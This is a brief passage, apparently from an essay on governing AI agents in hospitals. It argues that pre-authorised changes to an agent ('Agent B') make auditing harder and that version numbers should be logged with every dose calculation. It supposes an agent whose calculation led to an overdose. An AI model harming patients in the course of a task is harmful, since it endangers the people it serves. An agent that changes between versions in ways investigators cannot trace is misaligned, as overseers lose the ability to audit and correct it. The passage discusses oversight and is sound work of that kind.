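Changes authorised in advance also make auditing harder, because Agent B could calculate a dose on Monday and be a different version by Tuesday. The hospital would have to record the version number with every calculation. Otherwise, a later investigator might test the repaired agent and conclude that the overdose could never have happened.
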